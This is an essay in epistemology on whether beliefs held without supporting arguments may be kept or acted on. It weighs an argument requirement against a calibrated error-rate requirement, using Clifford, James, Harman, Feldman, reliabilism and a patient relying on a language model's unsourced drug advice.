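# Acting on beliefs without supporting arguments: reasons, error rates and language model answers

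## The question and the terms it needs

People hold many beliefs for which they can give no argument. Someone may recognise a cousin's voice on the phone, or feel sure that a colleague is lying, without being able to explain why. Philosophers working in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification, have long asked whether such beliefs are justified. A related question in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is what a person needs to know about a belief before risking anything on it. People now face both questions every day when they use language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text), because they cannot trace the basis of the answers.

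Take one case. A patient uses one medicine every day and wants to add a second for a few nights. She asks a language model, running without web search, whether she can take the two together. The reply is yes, with no source and no explanation, and she now believes that the combination is safe. Two rules bear on her situation:

- The argument requirement: a person who has no supporting argument for a belief should give the belief up.
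- The error-rate requirement: a person should act on a belief only with a calibrated estimate of the probability that it is false, whether or not the person has an argument for it.

A supporting argument consists of reasons that the person can state and that make the belief more likely to be true. An estimate is calibrated if it matches how often things turn out that way. The argument requirement concerns what the patient should do with her belief, while the error-rate requirement concerns what she needs before she swallows anything. Meeting the error-rate requirement is not enough to justify acting. If she knew that 40% of such replies were wrong, she would have met it, but she still shouldn't open the second box. How low the rate must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

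The two rules can disagree, as these everyday cases (with invented numbers) show.

| | Known error rate | No known error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Supporting argument** | A commuter expects to reach the station within 30 minutes. She has checked the route, and her log shows 3 late arrivals in 60 trips. | A tenant concludes that his landlord is about to sell, because surveyors came and the front door has new paint. He has never checked how often such deductions come true. |
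| **No supporting argument** | A receptionist recognises regular callers by voice. She cannot describe what she hears, but in 200 calls she named the wrong person 4 times. | A man has a feeling that his sister will ring tonight. He has never kept count of such feelings. |

The argument requirement allows the tenant to keep his belief, but the error-rate requirement rules out giving notice based on it. The receptionist has no argument, but she meets the error-rate requirement because she has a good estimate that she is wrong 2% of the time. The patient, like the man waiting for his sister's call, meets neither requirement. If she asks the model why and it explains how the liver breaks down the two drugs, she may have an argument, but she still won't know how often such replies are wrong. A good test of the model on drug-combination questions would tell her that, but it wouldn't give her an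 argument.

The receptionist could say, "I have named the right caller 196 times in 200, so this is probably Mr Okafor." That is a reason, and it makes her belief more likely to be true. If it counts as a supporting argument, then anyone with a good enough record automatically has one, and most of the disagreement between the rules disappears. To keep the rules distinct, one has to count only reasons about the matter itself, such as the caller's accent, and class the record as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a judgement or source is. This reading is stricter, but it is roughly what people want when they ask for an argument.

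### Holding, asserting and acting

The patient can believe that the combination is safe. She can also say so to her husband, who has the same two prescriptions, and she can take the pills. Discussions of unsupported belief often don't distinguish between believing, telling and acting, although the standards for them may well differ.

Telling the husband invites the question "How do you know?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes how philosophers have used the fact that this question is appropriate as evidence about the rules of assertion. Timothy Williamson infers that people must assert only what they know. Mikkel Gerken proposes that, for a central type of assertion, the speaker must be able to articulate reasons for the belief. Gerken's norm applies the argument requirement to speech instead of belief. The requirement looks more plausible for speech, since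 a listener can examine the speaker's reasons but not the speaker's hunch. An assertion can also be proper when the speaker doesn't believe it. In Jennifer Lackey's examples, speakers appreciate that their evidence is strong but cannot bring themselves to believe the conclusion, for reasons unrelated to evidence, and state it anyway.

A belief can also be good enough to hold but not good enough to act on. Gerken and Petersen, in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, recount a case from the philosopher Jessica Brown. A student asks why a surgeon consults the patient's record before removing a kidney. The answer is that of course she knows which kidney it is, but she shouldn't operate before checking. Some philosophers who think that knowledge is enough for action reply that the surgeon would be breaking a professional duty, which has nothing to do with how well she is placed to know.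 Gerken answered with a similar case, set in a minefield, that involves no professional duties. Others reply that with so much at stake she does not know after all, but on either view she should check the record first.

Asserting is a way of acting, so some philosophers try to derive the rules for assertion from a general norm for practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* covers this attempt and presents the case against it, by Brown and others, as compelling.

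### Belief, credence and calibration

To believe something is to regard it as true. A credence is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. In Jackson's example from *The relationship between belief and credence*, a person can believe both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, with a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Philosophers disagree over whether belief is just high credence or a separate state of mind. The patient's problem arises on both views.

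A ground is whatever a belief or answer is actually based on, whether or not anyone can state it. The receptionist's belief has a ground, something in the sound of the voice, even though she has no argument for it. A person can also forget the ground for a belief and still hold the belief.

Justification is what makes a belief proper to hold, given the aim of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes having a justification for a belief from holding the belief on that basis. Suppose the patient once read a reliable leaflet that approves the combination, but she believes in the combination only because of a horoscope. She has a justification, but her belief isn't based on it. Much of the dispute is about whether believers must be able to state their justification. Reliabilists, for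 example, judge a belief by whether the process that produced it generally produces true beliefs.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. It may count against the belief directly, as a printed warning about the two medicines would. It may also discredit the source of the belief, as when the patient repeats her question with the drug names in the other order and gets the opposite answer.

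A source's error rate is the share of its answers to a stated kind of question that are false. Its calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a trainee pharmacist answers 200 questions. She states 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 90 right, and states 60% on the other 100 and gets 60 right. She is calibrated at both levels, and her overall error rate is 50 in 200, or 25%. If she had got only 70 of the first 100 right, she would have been overconfident on those. A second trainee states 75% confidence on all 200 questions and gets 150 right. He is also calibrated and has the same error rate, but his confidence figures are much less useful to a customer because they don't show which answers to check.

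### The regress argument

The argument requirement faces an old difficulty. Aristotle gave an early version of it, and the modern version starts from the modest principle that nobody can justify a belief by inferring it from an unjustified one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who expects Fred to die soon because Fred has cancer. If the belief that Fred has cancer is only a hunch, the prediction is unsupported too. The argument then goes as follows.

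1. Suppose that every belief needs a supporting argument made of other beliefs.
2. The patient's belief that the combination is safe then needs one. Say she offers this: the leaflet lists no interaction, and leaflets list the dangerous ones.
3. Those premises are beliefs too. Each needs an argument, whose premises need arguments in turn.
4. So the chain goes on for ever, comes back to a belief already in it, or stops at a belief with no argument behind it.
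5. If it goes on for ever, she cannot complete it. If it comes back round, she is using a belief to support itself. If it stops, the last belief breaks the rule in step 1.

A stronger version of the principle adds that the person must have justification for thinking that the premises make the conclusion probable. Someone who predicts Fred's death from a short line on his palm seems to lack this justification. With this addition, every inference in the chain starts its own regress. Many philosophers think the addition is too demanding, and the five steps do not need it.

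Coherentists think a belief is justified by how well it fits with everything else the person believes, rather than by a line of support running from one belief to the next. Infinitists such as Peter Klein accept that the chain of reasons never ends. They point out that people arguably have infinitely many justified beliefs (2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on), so there may always be a further reason to give. Foundationalists accept that the chain stops. James Pryor thinks the best case for this view comes from examples such as a person's belief that she has a headache, which doesn't seem to rely on any other belief.

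Of these, only infinitism would let the argument requirement stand for every belief in the form given above, and few people accept it. Under the requirement, a person must be able to state their reasons, and people run out of reasons after a few rounds of "why?" A sceptic could still keep the requirement and give up every belief. The regress argument alone does not rule this out, since it shows only what justification must look like if there is any. But the sceptic would then have to give up the argument requirement too, because any argument for it would need further arguments without end.

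The conclusion is only that the argument requirement cannot hold for every belief. It may still hold for a great many, and a belief about drug combinations is unlikely to be an exception, because nobody can notice an interaction between two medicines before taking them as they would notice a headache.

### Clifford and James

The best-known dispute over unsupported belief dates from 1877, when the English mathematician Clifford published *The Ethics of Belief*. He described a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old, often-repaired ship. The owner has doubts, but he talks himself out of them and sincerely comes to believe that the ship is sound. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have been no less guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford's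 general rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

The shipowner had an argument, which was that his ship had come through many voyages and storms. He belongs with the tenant in the table above, and he could keep his belief under the argument requirement as stated. Clifford's rule is stricter here because it requires sufficient evidence, and the owner had stayed confident by not ordering an inspection.

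Clifford was more lenient about testimony. In a later part of *The Ethics of Belief* he allows someone who knows no chemistry to believe a chemist about how to make a substance, given reasonable grounds for trusting the chemist's honesty, knowledge and judgement. The believer has no chemical argument, only facts about the source, including that other chemists question and test such results. Clifford would not allow him to believe the same chemist's claim that an atom of oxygen has kept its exact weight throughout all time, because the chemist could not have found that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) treats Clifford's considered position as milder than his slogan. Lawrence's *Permission to believe* (2020) goes further and rewrites the slogan to exempt, among other things, moral beliefs and beliefs outside the believer's control. The patient does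 badly by Clifford's test for testimony, because a bare "yes" gives her no grounds for thinking that its source was in a position to know.

Clifford also considered the objection that only the shipowner's action was wrong, since he could have been certain his ship was safe and still had it examined. Clifford partly agreed, because a man who cannot give up a belief can still choose how to act. But he thought that a convinced man cannot investigate fairly, and that careless believing makes people credulous in general. He added that it is often a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, because acting is how one gets better evidence. That remark comes close to the error-rate requirement, because it bases action on probability rather than belief.

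In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James replied to Clifford that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that a person who believes nothing avoids errors only by giving up truths. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James allowed belief without sufficient evidence only when both possibilities have some appeal for the person, the choice is unavoidable and important, and evidence cannot settle it. In such a case, he held, leaving the question open is also a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth. He recommended waiting when the choice can wait, as it nearly always can in science.

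*Belief without Justification*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Jason Southworth and Chris Swoyer, objects that this kind of thinking often ignores base rates, meaning how often similar things turn out well. Nobody can prove in advance that a couple will be happy, but that doesn't mean the odds are even. The objection doesn't count against James's principle, because he excluded questions that evidence can settle. It does weaken his example of a man who hesitates to propose until he is sure that the woman will prove an angel, since there is usually some evidence about whether she will.

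The patient's choice is unavoidable in one sense, because tonight she either takes the second medicine or she doesn't. *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton notes on the essay, points out that "do X now or don't" always forces a choice, since declining amounts to choosing not to. James's permission still does not apply to her, because a pharmacist could settle the question in a minute. Besides, she only has to decide tonight what to do. She can leave the pill in its box with no opinion about whether it is safe, or take it at a credence of 0.99 without regarding the matter as closed. James left little room for this, because he measured belief by willingness to act. If belief and willingness to act are separate, the urgency of her choice gives her no reason to believe the reply, though it does give her a pressing need to know how likely the reply is to be wrong.

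## Whether lacking an argument is a reason to drop a belief

The regress argument showed that some beliefs must lack a supporting argument, but not which ones. Whether lacking an argument is a reason to drop a belief depends largely on how the person came to lack the argument.

- He may never have had one, like the man who feels that his sister will ring tonight.
- He may have forgotten it. Plenty of people know that India has more inhabitants than the United States and have no idea where they learned it.
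- He may have found out that it was a bad one. A mushroom picker decides from a field guide that a mushroom is edible, then reads that the printer swapped the captions on that page.

Under the argument requirement, all of these people should drop their beliefs. That is clearly good advice for the mushroom picker and clearly odd advice for the belief about India. The man's feeling about his sister is harder to judge, and philosophers disagree most about cases like his.

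### Forgotten arguments

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman made forgetting central to *Change in View* (1986), a book about how people should revise their beliefs and intentions. He contrasts two theories of when to give up a belief. On the foundations theory, people must keep track of their original justifications and abandon any belief for which they lack an adequate one. On the coherence theory, a person should abandon a belief only if she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. These theories are distinct from the similarly named foundationalism and coherentism, which concern where chains of reasons end.

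Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, reports Harman's argument from limited memory, which runs roughly as follows.

1. People cannot remember their original justifications for most of what they believe.
2. They shouldn't try to, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need.
3. On the foundations theory, they should therefore abandon most of their beliefs.
4. That is implausible, so the foundations theory is wrong.

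McGrath illustrates the first step with an example in *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism*. He knows that Rome and Carthage fought three Punic Wars. He can tell a very rough story of the wars, but it gives little support for the claim that there were exactly three. The forecast he has just looked at gives him better evidence of that kind for rain later this week. Yet he is more confident about the number of wars, and it is hard to say that he shouldn't be. How sure people may be of what they remember depends on more than the reasons they can give about the matter itself.

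McGrath also considers a harder case, in which you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, which is false, because your six-year-old son told you so. You were unreasonable to believe it then, but you have long since forgotten where it came from. McGrath thinks you are now rational to keep the belief, because it seems to you exactly like the rest of your historical knowledge, and if you dropped it while keeping the rest, you could give no reason for treating it differently. His opponents hold that memory preserves a belief's original standing, good or bad, so a belief formed irrationally stays irrational until some new reason supports it.

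McGrath has the stronger position on what you can be asked to do, since nobody can act on a fact that has left no trace in her mind. But being reasonable in holding the belief doesn't make it any safer to rely on. Anyone checking how far to trust your memory of history would have to count your belief about Hannibal as a mistake.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that it is sometimes right to keep a belief after the evidence for it has gone. In one example, you build a machine that makes a perfect copy of your kitchen with you sitting in it. Afterwards you and the copy have the same experiences and the same apparent memories. If you proportion your beliefs to that evidence, you should be about 50% confident that you are the copy, who never went to school. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original, because you knew in advance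 what the evidence would look like and never thought it would count against that belief.

One of Schwarz's arguments uses a bet. Before the copying, you pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. Afterwards, your confidence has dropped to about a half, so you sell the ticket back for $0.60. You have lost $0.30 for certain, through two trades that each looked good when you made them. You could also have foreseen that your confidence would move away from the truth. Schwarz considers the reply that losing information just has such effects. He answers that nothing forces you to become unsure, since you could have kept your earlier belief. He grants that proportioning belief to evidence may work well in ordinary life. If he is right, though, losing your evidence for a belief calls for a different response than receiving evidence against it.

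### Discredited arguments

Learning that one's reasons for a belief were bad is different from having no argument for it, and psychologists have studied how people respond. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) describe two experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. They gave participants false reports of success or failure at an unfamiliar task, then told them the reports were false.

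KevinMD's *The power of first impressions* (2023), an excerpt from a book by Anne Bremner and Doug Bremner, describes the first experiment. Participants each tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones in a set of 25. The experimenter mentioned that the average score was about 16 and, after each note, told participants whether they had judged it correctly. This feedback was based on a score of 24, 17 or 10 that the researchers had randomly assigned to each participant beforehand. The experimenter then explained this, showed participants the schedule with their assigned scores, and had them confirm that they understood. Afterward, participants estimated how many notes they had really judged correctly, how many the average student would, and how many they would if they tried again. Those assigned high scores still rated themselves higher than those assigned low scores did.

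Random assignment makes this result hard to excuse. Any participants who had their own grounds for thinking themselves good judges of people would have been spread roughly evenly across the three groups. If everyone had disregarded the invented score, the groups' average answers would therefore have been about the same.

In the second experiment, observers watched and listened. After an ordinary debriefing, which explained only that the scores were random, both participants and observers largely kept their first impressions. Some groups heard a fuller debriefing, which also described how impressions outlast the evidence for them. Ross and colleagues found that this generally corrected participants' impressions of themselves. According to KevinMD, it was much less effective for observers.

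Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing*, found something similar for memories of an event. In their first study, 373 participants watched a short video of a thief stealing a wallet. Leading questions suggested to some of them that he had taken a camera. About a week later, some participants still endorsed the false details despite being debriefed. In a second study, with 439 participants, a debriefing that named and described the false details removed the effect. People can evidently let go of a discredited belief, but it helps to tell them exactly which belief has lost its support.

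People lose track of which evidence produced which belief. After debriefing, a participant may accept that her score meant nothing but never connect this with her new opinion that she reads people well. She then doesn't positively believe that her reasons for the opinion are bad, so Harman's coherence theory allows her to keep it, contrary to the ordinary judgement that keeping such a belief is irrational. In *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, Godden (2012) defends the ordinary judgement without relying on the foundations theory. He argues that debriefing is a case of positive undermining, which the coherence theory itself counts as a reason to give a belief up.

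The design of the 1975 experiment favours Godden's view. The participant learned that her score was invented and answered a question about her real score minutes later, so she can hardly have forgotten the connection. The case would be less clear for a broader opinion of herself months later. To explain a score of 24, she may have correctly recalled that friends confide in her. But she looked for that memory because of the score, and might have recalled people she had misjudged if the experimenter had told her 10, so she should discount it. Her best excuse for keeping the belief would be distrust of the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus point out that participants have just learned that the experimenter deceives people, and may suspect another trick. A participant who thinks so has a reason to hold on to her score, though not a very good one once she has seen the schedule.

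A person can give up a discredited belief without adopting its opposite. A participant who learns that her score of 24 was invented should go back to whatever she would have guessed without it, perhaps the average of 16 if she still trusts that figure. The mushroom picker's only reason to think the mushroom is poisonous is that many mushrooms are.

A belief's source can be both forgotten and discredited. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2016) imagines Brown, who learned a fact years ago from a textbook called *United States History*. She has forgotten where she learned it, and now discovers that the book is mostly false. Her twin learned the same fact from a different book and makes the same discovery. If the discovery removes Brown's justification, she loses it and her twin doesn't, although neither can tell any difference. People remember their sources badly, so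 they would be losing justification all the time without noticing. If the discovery leaves her justification alone, everyone who has forgotten reading the book may keep the beliefs they got from it, even though nobody may now form a belief from it. Frise concludes that forgotten evidence plausibly doesn't justify anything.

In one variant of the case, considering how likely Brown is to be wrong gives a less drastic answer. Suppose she remembers reading the book but not which facts came from it. She holds 200 beliefs about American history, of which about 20 came from the book, and 12 of those are false. If 9 of the other 180 are also false, then 21 of the 200 are wrong, or 10.5%. If she had previously assumed that about 5% were wrong, she should now be somewhat less sure of every belief on the subject whose source she can't recall, but she needn't drop any of them. If she doesn't remember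 the book at all, she has learned little, because she already knew that bad textbooks exist.

### Whether holding a belief supports it

Harman's rule belongs to a family of views that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* divides into three types. All three favour keeping existing beliefs, but their claims differ in strength.

- Differential conservatism: a person may keep a belief after learning that a rival has equally good evidence.
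- Perseverance conservatism: people may go on believing something until they meet a particular reason to stop.
- Generation conservatism: believing something in itself provides a degree of justification for it.

Lawrence Sklar defends the differential version. On this view, a mechanic who has blamed a rattle on a loose exhaust may keep her belief after learning that a worn bearing would explain the rattle just as well. Hamid Vahid, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that the discovery should make her less sure, since she may have misjudged the evidence, and that every further rival should make her less sure still. The objection is hard to resist in terms of credence, because two incompatible explanations with equal support cannot both deserve a credence above 0.5. The mechanic may have good practical reasons to check the exhaust first, but she shouldn't tell the customer that the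 exhaust is the cause.

The generation version, which Roderick Chisholm defended, is the boldest and the most disputed. Its best argument is that people cannot discard all their beliefs and start again. They have to rely on the beliefs they have, including those about which methods are reliable, so these beliefs must have some justification to begin with. Roger White replies that the same reasoning would justify avoiding every challenge. If I am convinced of something, I also think that changing my mind would be a mistake, so I would be justified in refusing to hear the other side.

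Another problem with the generation version is that people could create support for a belief by making up their minds. Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of rain and a walker decides to believe it will rain. Her decision doesn't make rain any likelier, yet on this version her belief now has more support than the forecast alone gives it. Defenders reply that additional evidence sometimes adds nothing to what a person already has, and that believing may be such a case. That removes the walker's extra support, but it doesn't explain why believing should count when a person has no other evidence.

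David Christensen compares two beliefs for which he can cite no grounds. He believes that India has more people than the United States, but he has forgotten the source. He also flips a coin, which lands out of sight, and decides without looking that it came up tails. Keeping the belief about India seems quite reasonable, while keeping the belief about the coin does not. If conservatism explained why keeping the first is reasonable, it should make keeping the second reasonable too. Christensen explains the difference by pointing to his other beliefs, which support the one about India but not the one about the coin. He believes that he must have got the India belief from a reliable source, and that nobody has ever contradicted him even though his family often discusses both countries.

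Vahid answers that the cases are less alike than they look. In the coin case, Christensen never had any evidence to forget. In the India case, he has forgotten only who told him, and he still knows that the person was reliable. Neither is a pure case of forgotten evidence, so neither refutes a rule designed for such cases.

This protects perseverance conservatism from the coin example but weakens the case for it. If even the belief about India has present support, one of the most natural examples no longer shows that people may keep beliefs that have none. Vahid offers an explanation that doesn't rely on conservatism. On his account, a belief can stay justified because it was well grounded at the start and nothing has turned up against it, even if the believer has forgotten the grounds and can no longer show that it is justified. Reliabilists and their opponents disagree about whether a belief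 can be justified when the believer can't defend it.

The error-rate requirement explains more simply what is wrong with the belief about the coin. Christensen knows that such guesses are wrong half the time, and that error rate is too high. If he knew that the coin was heavily weighted towards tails, the same belief about the same unseen coin would be acceptable.

*The virtues of epistemic conservatism* (McCain, 2008) is one of two attempts to repair conservatism by adding conditions that deal with the coin example. It proposes a new formulation meant to withstand the objections to earlier ones. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a belief loses its protection if the reasons for its negation are better, or if the reasons are equal and the negation fits at least as well with everything else the person believes. Heads fits as well as tails, so the person has to drop the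 belief in tails. But then, as Vahid complains, evidence and fit determine whether the belief is kept, and the mere fact of believing it contributes very little.

McGrath widens the range of things that can defeat a belief. A roulette player who thinks that red is due after a run of black still remembers his reasoning and thinks it is sound, but he has everything he needs to see that it isn't. McGrath suggests that this is enough to take away his right to the belief. In the Hannibal case, the believer has long since lost what he would need to discover such a mistake. So a bad argument undermines a belief more when the believer still remembers it than when he has forgotten it. This seems right, although it oddly favors people who forget their arguments.

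Abelard Podgorski's version of conservatism is the most useful for anyone who has to act. He thinks people may leave a belief alone until they have some special reason to reconsider it, though he doesn't think that believing something supports it. One such reason is that it has become important whether the belief is true. Someone who vaguely believes that two medicines mix safely can leave the belief alone for years. When she is about to take them both, she has a reason to reconsider, and Podgorski concedes that his view does not then defend reaffirming the belief without some information about how reliable it is. His conservatism therefore covers beliefs that aren't in use, and stops applying at about the point where the error-rate requirement starts to apply.

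### How things seem, and what survives criticism

Michael Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, then in the absence of defeaters she has at least some degree of justification for believing it. He calls this phenomenal conservatism. It differs from the generation version because the justification comes from the seeming, not from the belief itself. It therefore doesn't support Christensen's belief that the coin on the far side of the sofa is tails, since nothing made it seem to be tails and he merely decided that it was. If it really seems to the man that his sister will ring, he would have some justification for believing it, even if he never had an argument.

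On Huemer's principle, a seeming gives some degree of justification, but the principle doesn't specify how much, and seemings have many sources. McGrath gives the example of a parent whose wish for a brown-eyed baby makes the baby's eyes look brown. It is hard to accept that the look justifies the belief, even if the parent doesn't know about the influence. Seemings can also outlast belief. Greenspan and Loftus describe an earlier study in which interviewers led people to "remember" a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After debriefing, 38% of those who had formed the false memory no longer believed in the ride but still had traces of the memory. One said that his father must be telling the truth, but that he still had images of the balloon. Huemer's principle gives the right result here, because the father's word is a defeater and the images no longer justify anything. But most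 remembered facts come with no images, so vivid seemings like these can't be what supports them.

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that no belief is justified, whether by argument, by memory or by how things seem, and that evidence never even makes a theory probable. They treat beliefs as conjectures that people should expose to criticism, drop if they fail and keep for the time being if they survive. On this view, lacking an argument is no reason to drop a belief, because no belief has an argument that justifies it. Critical rationalists think the regress argument proves this. They also hold that discrediting a source does not refute its claims. On their view, the mushroom picker's guide never justified any belief, so the swapped captions remove no justification. They think she should ask what test could have shown that the mushroom was not edible, and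 whether anyone has done that test.

That is often good advice. The belief about India could have been checked in any almanac, and the feeling about the sister will be tested by midnight. But the picker also has to decide what to eat for supper. Suppose an expert has checked one mushroom for every sign of poison and found none, while nobody has examined another. If passing the examination makes the first mushroom more likely to be safe, then passing it is a justification for eating that one. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why she should prefer it. Popper's answer was that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because there is no better alternative. By that rule she should choose the examined mushroom, but she still doesn't know whether either is safe enough to eat.

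### Feldman's reply to Harman

Feldman objects that Harman's two theories leave out an obvious alternative, which is that a person can lose her original justification for a belief and have a new one in its place. In 1989 Feldman no longer knew how he had come to believe that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about the identity of prominent politicians were generally right, and that nobody had recently corrected him when he spoke about the governor. That information justified his belief at the time. More generally, he says, what people know about the accuracy of their memory on a topic currently justifies many of the things they remember about it.

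Feldman's reply rejects the third step of Harman's argument. People who forget their original reasons don't have to abandon most of their beliefs, because many of those beliefs have acquired this other kind of support. Feldman also wants to avoid the opposite extreme, on which every belief is justified until something positively undermines it. Suppose his family has planned a picnic for next Sunday, and he hopes and believes that it will be sunny. He has no meteorological evidence and no reason to think that his hunches about Sunday's weather tend to come true. Feldman thinks this belief is unjustified, even though he doesn't believe that his reasons for it are bad.

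Schwarz describes a similar reply for someone who once heard from a renowned biologist that frogs have three livers, and has forgotten the conversation. If she has reason to think that she generally forms beliefs about animal anatomy only on relevant evidence, then holding this one is a sign that she once had evidence for it. Frise goes further, saying that people have some indirect evidence for anything they believe, because they have reason to think that they are rational and that most of their beliefs are justified. But evidence that general is very weak. It would give some support even to the belief about Sunday, so Feldman was right to ask for a track record on the particular subject.

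If Feldman is right, an estimate of one's error rate is itself a kind of justification. Someone who requires an error rate but not an argument therefore still requires a reason, though it can be about how often the believer is wrong. Feldman's case also shows that requiring an argument is too strict for beliefs based on memory if only reasons about the matter itself count.

Feldman knew that his memory was "generally right", which was enough for him to believe that Cuomo was governor and to say so over dinner, but it isn't a calibrated estimate. A printer about to print 100,000 ballot papers would want to know whether "generally" meant 90% or 99.9%, and would do better to look up who was governor. The error-rate requirement, which applies to action, is therefore stricter than Feldman's.

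The fact that nobody has corrected him is evidence only if people would have spoken up had he been wrong. New Yorkers would probably correct someone who named the wrong governor. Hardly anyone discusses the livers of frogs, so years without contradiction on that subject are almost no evidence. Christensen's argument about India rests on the same assumption, which is why it matters that his family talks about both countries.

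A different worry, from McGrath, is that replies of this kind ask too much. A small child can be rational in remembering where the biscuits are without having any beliefs about the accuracy of her memory. Adults, too, seldom base a remembered fact on evidence; they simply go on believing it. Both observations are fair, and they suggest that track records can't be the only reason it is rational to keep a memory. They matter less for an adult who is asking whether she should still trust a memory, because she is already thinking about her memory and can use whatever she knows about it.

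She remembers being right about politicians and remembers that nobody corrected her, so she is using her memory to check her memory. This is a small problem for any one topic, because she can write down her answers and compare them with a list of governors. But she can't check everything at once, because she would have to take other abilities for granted to read the list and trust the comparison. The error-rate requirement, like the argument requirement, would lead to a regress if every estimate first needed another estimate to support it.

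### When a missing argument counts as evidence

A missing argument can still be strong evidence that a belief is false. In probability theory, the strength of that evidence depends on how often true claims of the same kind lack a findable argument, compared with false ones.

Suppose a visitor is told that a bus runs from her village to the hospital, and she gives this a credence of 0.8. She then searches for a timetable and finds none. Say that such a search comes up empty for 5% of real routes and for 90% of imaginary ones (in the other 10% she finds an old timetable for a route that no longer exists). By Bayes' theorem, her new credence is

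0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18.

She should now think that there is probably no bus. Compare a man who remembers, also with a credence of 0.8, that his grandmother's kitchen door was green. He looks for a photograph or a relative who can confirm it, and finds neither. Very few memories of this kind leave such support behind, so say that 90% of the true ones lack it and 95% of the false ones do. His new credence is

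0.8 × 0.90 / (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.91 ≈ 0.79.

Counting out 1,000 claims of each kind, of which 800 are true and 200 false, shows where the difference comes from.

| | True claims with no argument | False claims with no argument | Credence if the search fails | Credence if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus route | 40 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen door | 720 of 800 | 190 of 200 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

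Requiring an argument for a belief is a good rule of thumb where a person could usually find arguments for true claims but not for false ones. It therefore works well for beliefs about bus routes but poorly for beliefs about kitchen doors.

The calculation assumes that the visitor has searched. Suppose she only glances at one bus stop and finds nothing. A glance would find nothing for 60% of real routes and 95% of imaginary ones, so her credence falls from 0.8 to about 0.72. If she hasn't looked at all, her credence should stay at 0.8. The critical rationalist's advice has the same limit, since passing a test gives a belief little support if a false belief would have passed too.

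The starting figure of 0.8 also must not already reflect the lack of an argument. The receptionist could give no reasons for any of the calls in her record, so its 2% error rate already reflects that lack. If she lowered her confidence again for having no argument, she would be counting the same fact twice. Forgetting a source is usually similar. People know they will forget where they learned most things, and they forget the sources of true beliefs about as often as those of false ones. If someone can't remember where she read something about India, that is almost no evidence about whether it is true. It would be different if she normally remembered her sources on the subject and this belief were the only exception.

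Finding an argument can be as uninformative as failing to find one. If a clever friend can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, hearing his case for a claim gives no reason to change a credence of 0.8 in it. The tenant who deduced that his landlord was about to sell may have an equally uninformative argument without knowing it.

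## Reliable judgement that comes without reasons

Suppose the receptionist who recognises callers by voice had never counted her mistakes. She would still have named the wrong person in 4 calls out of 200, but nobody would know. Philosophers disagree about whether her beliefs about who was calling would be justified. Internalists say that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the person who holds it. Externalists say that justification can depend partly on facts the person doesn't know, such as how often she misidentifies callers. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 50.5% of 1,621 respondents accepted or leaned towards externalism, against 35.7% for internalism, according to PhilPeople's *Epistemic justification*.

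### Goldman's theory

The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, which says that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, reached this view by comparing ways of forming beliefs. People ordinarily think well of seeing, remembering and careful reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs, and badly of wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often produce false ones. A more reliable process also makes a belief better justified. Someone who watched a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing that it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it in the distance, because people make more mistakes about things they only glimpse. Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable a process must be, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*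 (2008) says that it presumably has to be right a good deal more than half the time.

This theory rejects the argument requirement. On Goldman's view, something must make a belief justified, but the believer needn't be able to say what it is, or even know that the belief is justified. The receptionist's beliefs are justified if her ear is reliable enough, whether or not she counts her mistakes.

Memory and reasoning need a separate rule, since even a perfect memory will preserve a false belief. Goldman requires that they mostly give true beliefs when they start from true ones, and that the beliefs they start from be justified. The belief about India is therefore justified if its forgotten source was a good one, while the belief about Hannibal, which came from a six-year-old, is not. Seeing, by contrast, doesn't start from other beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*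 points out that beliefs from such processes don't set off a regress, because they don't get their justification from further beliefs.

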